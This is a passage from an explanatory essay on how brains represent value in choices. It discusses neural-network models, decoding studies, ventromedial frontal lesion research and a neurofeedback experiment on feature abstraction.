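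More than 80 per cent of the networks' units responded to prizes, probabilities, the positions of the gambles and the final choice. None responded to value alone. A prize of 0.2 with a probability of 0.8 has the same expected value, 0.16, as a prize of 0.8 with a probability of 0.2. A unit that represented value on a common scale would respond equally to both gambles, but even units in the last hidden layer responded differently. The networks fully combined prizes and probabilities only when they made the choice.

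Balasubramani and colleagues say that their network probably does not directly reflect how brains work. It does show that a system can choose well without a separate value stage, so finding value signals in a brain is not enough to show that the brain has such a stage. In the monkey recordings, most units encoded value at some point, but only 7 per cent of those in the orbitofrontal cortex and 10 per cent in the anterior cingulate did so for more than half the delay before the reward. The researchers could still extract a stable value signal from the same population.

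A person's values can form a hierarchy whether or not the brain computes them in separate stages. Ruth could judge her evenings by the music and the company, and the music by the playing and the programme, even if every neuron involved contributed to all of these judgements. Someone whose values are a plain sum, with no hierarchy, could also have a brain with clearly separated stages.

Another problem is that researchers may be able to decode information the brain doesn't use for the decision. Suzuki and colleagues could also decode all four nutrients from the primary visual cortex, which mainly represented simple visual properties. Perhaps foods rich in vitamins often look alike, as green vegetables do. A program can use that resemblance even if the visual cortex contributes nothing to the person's beliefs about vitamins.

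*Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) describes a study in which people were told to focus on different attributes of social or dietary choices. How well the researchers could decode an attribute from the lateral prefrontal cortex depended on these instructions. They could decode every attribute from part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower part of the medial region) whatever the instructions were, so decoding from that area alone would not have revealed which attributes people had been told to use.

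### Changing the brain

Studies of people with brain damage provide some of the causal evidence that recordings lack. Vaidya and Fellows review studies of damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex. When judging politicians, patients with this damage gave less weight than other people did to how competent a candidate looked, but about the usual weight to attractiveness. When judging art, they gave less weight to how emotional a work was, but about the usual weight to how concrete or balanced it was.

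Emotion in a painting may depend on how simpler features combine. Tears on a face, for example, suggest grief at a funeral but joy at a wedding. In another experiment, patients learned the values of invented objects. They chose well when they could add up the values of an object's parts, but had trouble when the value depended on the combination of two parts.

| Object | Value if the parts add up | Value if the combination matters |
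|---|---|---|
| Round body, curly tail | 3 | 3 |
| Round body, straight tail | 2 | 0 |
| Long body, curly tail | 1 | 0 |
| Long body, straight tail | 0 | 3 |

The numbers are invented, but the last column shows why an object's value can't be found by adding up the values of its features. A curly tail makes a round object more valuable and a long one less valuable. Similarly, someone with a taste for novelty might enjoy Haydn only after new music, and new music only after Haydn, so the value of each depends on what came before. The ventromedial frontal lobe might therefore matter for a taste for novelty, although the experiments did not test this.

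This is the strongest evidence here that the brain treats some layered features differently from simple ones, because damage affected one kind and largely spared the other. The evidence is still imprecise, since injuries rarely follow the boundaries between brain regions. Vaidya and Fellows also leave open whether the patients cannot combine features or cannot form an overall idea of an object.

Ventromedial frontal damage does not remove people's preferences. *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating* found that patients rated artworks consistently and chose in line with their ratings, though their ratings were less like other people's than usual. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) had patients choose repeatedly among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles.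 Their choices varied more than other people's but were compatible with a transitive ranking. This region is therefore probably not the single place where the brain ranks options, if there is one.

Researchers can also change brain activity without damaging anything. Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, had 33 people learn which fruit various cartoon creatures preferred. The creatures differed in colour, stripes and mouth direction, but only two of these features mattered at a time, and people had to discover which. Someone who tracked all three features had eight kinds of creature to learn, while someone who ignored the irrelevant feature had only four. People who ignored the irrelevant feature learned faster.

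As people learned, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex prioritized the relevant features, partly through its connection with the visual cortex. To test whether value could cause this selection, Cortese and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they rewarded a pattern of brain activity that represented one feature. This led people to base their decisions on the simpler description of the creatures. So value is built from features, but it also helps determine which features people use. A model that first works out a fixed list of features and then adds up their worth would miss that influence, even if it predicted every rating.
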